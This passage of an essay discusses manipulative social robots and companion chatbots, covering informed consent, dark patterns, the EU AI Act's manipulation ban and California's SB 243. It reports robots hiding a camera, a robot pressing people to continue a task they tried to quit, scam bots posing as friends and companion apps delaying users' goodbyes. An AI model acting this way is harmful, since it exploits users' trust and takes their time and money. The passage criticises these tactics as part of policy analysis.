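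The shop benefits from this, but Jack might not. If he could get the sweater sooner elsewhere, his sense of commitment would only waste his time. He would probably object if the robot explained that it had tried to make him feel bad about leaving. The robot could instead tell him that it needs another minute and that a human assistant is free at the till, so that if he still waited, it would be because waiting suited him.

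### Informed consent and dark patterns

In medicine, informed consent requires patients to understand what they are agreeing to. Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues (2025) apply this standard to social robots in *Knowledge Isn’t Power*. They identify two obstacles. A robot's appearance can mislead people about what it can do, and its social influence can make it harder for even well-informed people to choose freely. They ask designers to reduce the mismatch between appearance and ability, and to avoid undermining people's decisions about whether to interact with the robot.

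The main example is a Nao robot that works with a child who has autism, partly to change the child's behaviour. The child may tell it secrets without realising that it can record them, and the parents may have to accept or reject its contract as a whole. All three conditions of the test are difficult to meet because someone else chose the goal, the child may not understand an explanation, and the parents may have to give up the robot to avoid one of its features.

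Berzuk and colleagues also discuss dark patterns, which are designs that steer people into choices they would not otherwise make. A robot might be able to hand someone an object but not take it back, so the person has to keep it. Another might close its eyes while still watching through a camera elsewhere on its body. In a field study they cite, people helped a robot for nearly 30% longer when its script matched their cultural background.

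The philosopher John Danaher considers it a betrayal when a robot hides an ability, as the robot with closed eyes does. He is less worried about robots that pretend to have abilities they lack, because believing them should mostly make people overcautious. But this reasoning fails for a robot that pretends to rely on someone, because a person who believes it may give up time or money. Berzuk and colleagues raise a similar concern about children who believe a robot is their friend.

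The title of Berzuk and colleagues' paper overstates how little knowledge helps, since people's beliefs about the machine mattered in some of the experiments described earlier. The paper itself describes a study in which a robot urged people to continue a tedious task after they tried to quit. The researchers had told them they could stop at any time, but nearly half obeyed the robot. Some said they obeyed because they believed robots could not respond to anything unexpected. Knowing that they could walk away without the robot's agreement might have helped these people more than a reminder that it was a machine, which they did not need.

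Berzuk and colleagues, who write mainly from a Canadian legal perspective, also compare robot makers to bars. A bar profits when customers drink more, but drinking makes them less able to look after themselves, so the law requires the bar to take steps to protect them. A company that profits from lowering people's guard might have a similar duty. For a companion app, this could mean letting users leave when they say goodbye.

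### What existing laws cover

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned some uses of subliminal and purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques by AI. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. A related ban, which also requires significant harm, covers AI that exploits people's age, disability, or social or economic situation, but does not mention loneliness.

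The Act's introductory notes are particularly relevant to the two robots discussed above. They state that the bans should not affect lawful medical treatment, including physical rehabilitation, if it follows medical standards such as obtaining explicit consent. They also state that common, lawful commercial practices such as advertising are not in themselves harmful manipulation.

California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. As signed in October 2025, it covers chatbots that can meet people's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, but exempts bots used only for customer service. The operator must disclose that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable user might think it was human. If the operator knows a user is a minor, the operator must also remind them, at least every three hours, to take a break and that the chatbot is not human.

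The table gives a likely reading of how these rules apply, though courts could take a different view:

| Case | EU ban on manipulation | California's law |
|---|---|---|
| Companion app that delays goodbyes | Only if the delays cause significant harm | Requires some notices but does not ban the tactic |
| Scam chatbot that poses as a friend | Yes, if it is likely to cost the victim a lot of money | May require it to disclose that it is an AI |
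| Rehabilitation robot | Probably not, if it follows medical standards and the patient consents | Only if it also acts as a companion |
| Shop robot that keeps a customer waiting | Probably not, because the harm is small | No, if it only provides customer service |

The laws are poorly suited to cases where people know they are dealing with a machine. Scam chatbots are the clearest target, but criminals are unlikely to obey either law. Companion apps have more reason to comply, but their tactics may take only a minute or so of each user's time at once, which is hard to call significant harm. A reminder every three hours would not have appeared in the 15-minute conversations with Jessie.

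An earlier draft of California's bill came closer to addressing the farewell tactics. It required operators to take reasonable steps to stop companion chatbots from encouraging people to use them more, but legislators removed this requirement before the bill passed.

Disclosure rules would work better if they covered what users don't already know. For instance, someone who chose an AI companion may not realise that the company earns more when she keeps using it. Telling people only that a partner is a machine can also make them less cooperative.

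Regulating what the app does may be simpler for farewell tactics. A rule could require the app to accept a goodbye without adding a plea or a hook, and a regulator could check compliance by sending a few hundred test farewells, much as De Freitas and colleagues did. The rule would need an exception for goodbyes that suggest the user might harm herself, when the app should offer help before accepting the goodbye.
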